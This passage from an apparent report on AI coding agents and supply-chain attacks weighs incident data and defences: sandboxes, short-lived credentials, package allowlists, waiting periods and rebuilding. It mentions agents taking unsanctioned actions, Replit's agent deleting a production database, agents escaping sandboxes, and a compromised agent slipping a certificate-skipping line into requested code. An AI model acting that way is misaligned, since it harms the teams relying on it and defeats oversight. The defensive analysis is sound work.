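Past incidents are the best reason to doubt that the argument matters much in practice. The largest, such as the axios hijacking, the TanStack attack and the tampered Claude Code extension, involved ordinary malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a detection system that found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, and reports that 94.4% of malicious packages attacked during installation. Even attacks aimed at AI tools tend to include traditional malware that a scanner can look for. Liu and colleagues cite a Snyk study in which 91% of confirmed malicious skills combined such malware with prompt injection.

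The record somewhat overrepresents attacks made through malicious package versions. Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 established npm packages with malicious versions between April 2023 and September 2026, but the count came from malware advisories, which have to name a malicious version. If a compromised agent wrote an insecure line into a team's own code, that line would probably be recorded as a vulnerability, or not at all.

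That bias doesn't show that hidden cases are common. If a lack of recorded cases supported the theory, no evidence could count against it. A simpler explanation for the lack is that ordinary malware still works and takes less effort. OWASP (2025) lists supply-chain vulnerabilities among the ten main risks for AI agents, so practitioners take the category seriously, but the list doesn't measure how often they are exploited. A team with little time should deal with stolen credentials and malicious packages first. Its existing checks are well suited to much of that work but less reliable against a helpful agent that leaves one ordinary-looking flaw.

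### Limiting the tool instead of judging it

If nobody can reliably tell malicious help from honest help, a team can restrict what any agent can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has called for "deterministic guardrails", strict rules that limit what code can do even if it is compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*.

The six agencies' guidance similarly advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing risks and reversing mistakes over efficiency. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many software teams already use agents well beyond those limits, so the advice on how to restrict the agents they have is more practical for them.

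### Sandboxes

The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency recommends sandboxes, or isolated environments, where the network blocks all connections except those allowed. According to the news site DIGIT, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance, the most robust choice for particularly risky work.

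Terok, the system that Vyskočil and colleagues built, shows what a sandbox for coding involves. It has four main safeguards:

- A container keeps the agent away from the rest of the developer's machine.
- A firewall blocks connections that the user hasn't approved.
- A vault holds the login credentials and adds them to the agent's messages after they leave the container, so the agent can use a service without ever having the key.
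- A separate copy of the repository receives the agent's commits, and the user decides which of them to pass on.

None of these controls has to recognise an attack. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker would have gained control of a container instead of a laptop, and the firewall could have stopped the setup script from fetching its second command. But a sandbox that encloses only the agent's commands would not contain a tampered editor extension, because the extension runs in the editor.

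A sandboxed agent may be unable to look up documentation or install a package until somebody grants an exception, and these exceptions accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent systems in production, 16 of which let users set boundaries, and found that "always allow" choices widen these boundaries while nothing systematically narrows them again. They attribute the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to an overly broad sandbox configuration. The NCSC says agents may also find weaknesses in a sandbox and escape.

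Finished code has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and any harmful line in it leaves too. Vyskočil and colleagues rely on the user to examine the commits before passing them on, and admit that this is "certainly not trivial", particularly if the agent is hiding something. NVIDIA explicitly leaves users to deal with manipulated output in its advice on sandboxes for coding agents.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

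The six agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when the job is done, and limiting each one to the resources the job needs. A thief then has little time to use a stolen credential and can do less with it. The Cline attacker published a release using a token that still worked eight days after the weakness became public, by which time a token limited to one job would have expired.

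Somebody has to work out what access each task needs, and a long task can fail when its credential expires. An attacker already inside a running job can also use the credential immediately, as the TanStack attackers did with a temporary token. And an agent needs only permission to edit files, which it must have anyway, to write a download function that skips certificate checking.

### Approved packages and waiting periods

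OWASP advises organisations to keep a list of approved packages, and the six agencies recommend a similar list of tools and versions. Such a list blocks packages whose names a model invented and the attacker's package that a malicious skill recommends. It would also have blocked the unregistered names in companies' documentation that Schneier reported. Maintaining the list takes work, and developers have to wait for new packages to be approved.

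Rules of this kind need careful exceptions. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional setting in pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release had. In one version of pnpm, the setting blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. A single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures. Developers can exempt an exact version, which lets in only the release they have reviewed, but 290 public repositories exempted whole packages. Exempting all of axios to accept a legitimate release would also have let in one of the attacker's releases.

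A waiting period holds back every new release for a fixed time, regardless of its contents. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted a waiting period in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, by the end of April 2026. The most common delay was seven days. In July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default and exempted security updates.

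Waiting delays useful updates as well as malicious ones, and it helps only if scanners or users who don't wait examine the release in the meantime. Tanaka and colleagues measured adoption and did not test whether waiting prevents incidents. A week is also much shorter than the 71 months that an ordinary vulnerability can remain unpublished. In the download function, the harmful line is in the team's own code, so neither a package list nor a waiting period applies to it.

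### Independent rebuilding

Independent rebuilding exposes tampering during the build without anybody having to recognise a backdoor. But a team has to make its builds repeatable and maintain a second environment, and the two environments mustn't share a corrupt tool. The attack through `strip` shows that using a different compiler is not enough if both builds use the same infected utility. Rebuilding also doesn't expose a flaw in the source code, because every faithful build reproduces it.

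### The harmful line in the requested code

All these limits let the harmful line through because the agent has to be able to deliver the code the developer asked for. Limits on the finished application can do more. For example, the NCSC suggests that AI could help maintain a list of web addresses that an application is allowed to contact. Such a list wouldn't suit the download function, which has to accept any address a user pastes.

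The team could, however, send the application's outgoing connections through a proxy that checks certificates itself. Removing the application's own check would then do much less harm, whether a compromised agent or a tired programmer did it. But the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, which makes it an attractive target, and it protects only against dangers that someone foresaw.

For other flaws, somebody still has to judge the code. OWASP recommends that people write their own tests for security-critical functions such as authentication and cryptography. To write such a test for a download function, a person has to know what a safe one would do, but doesn't have to work out whether the agent was compromised.
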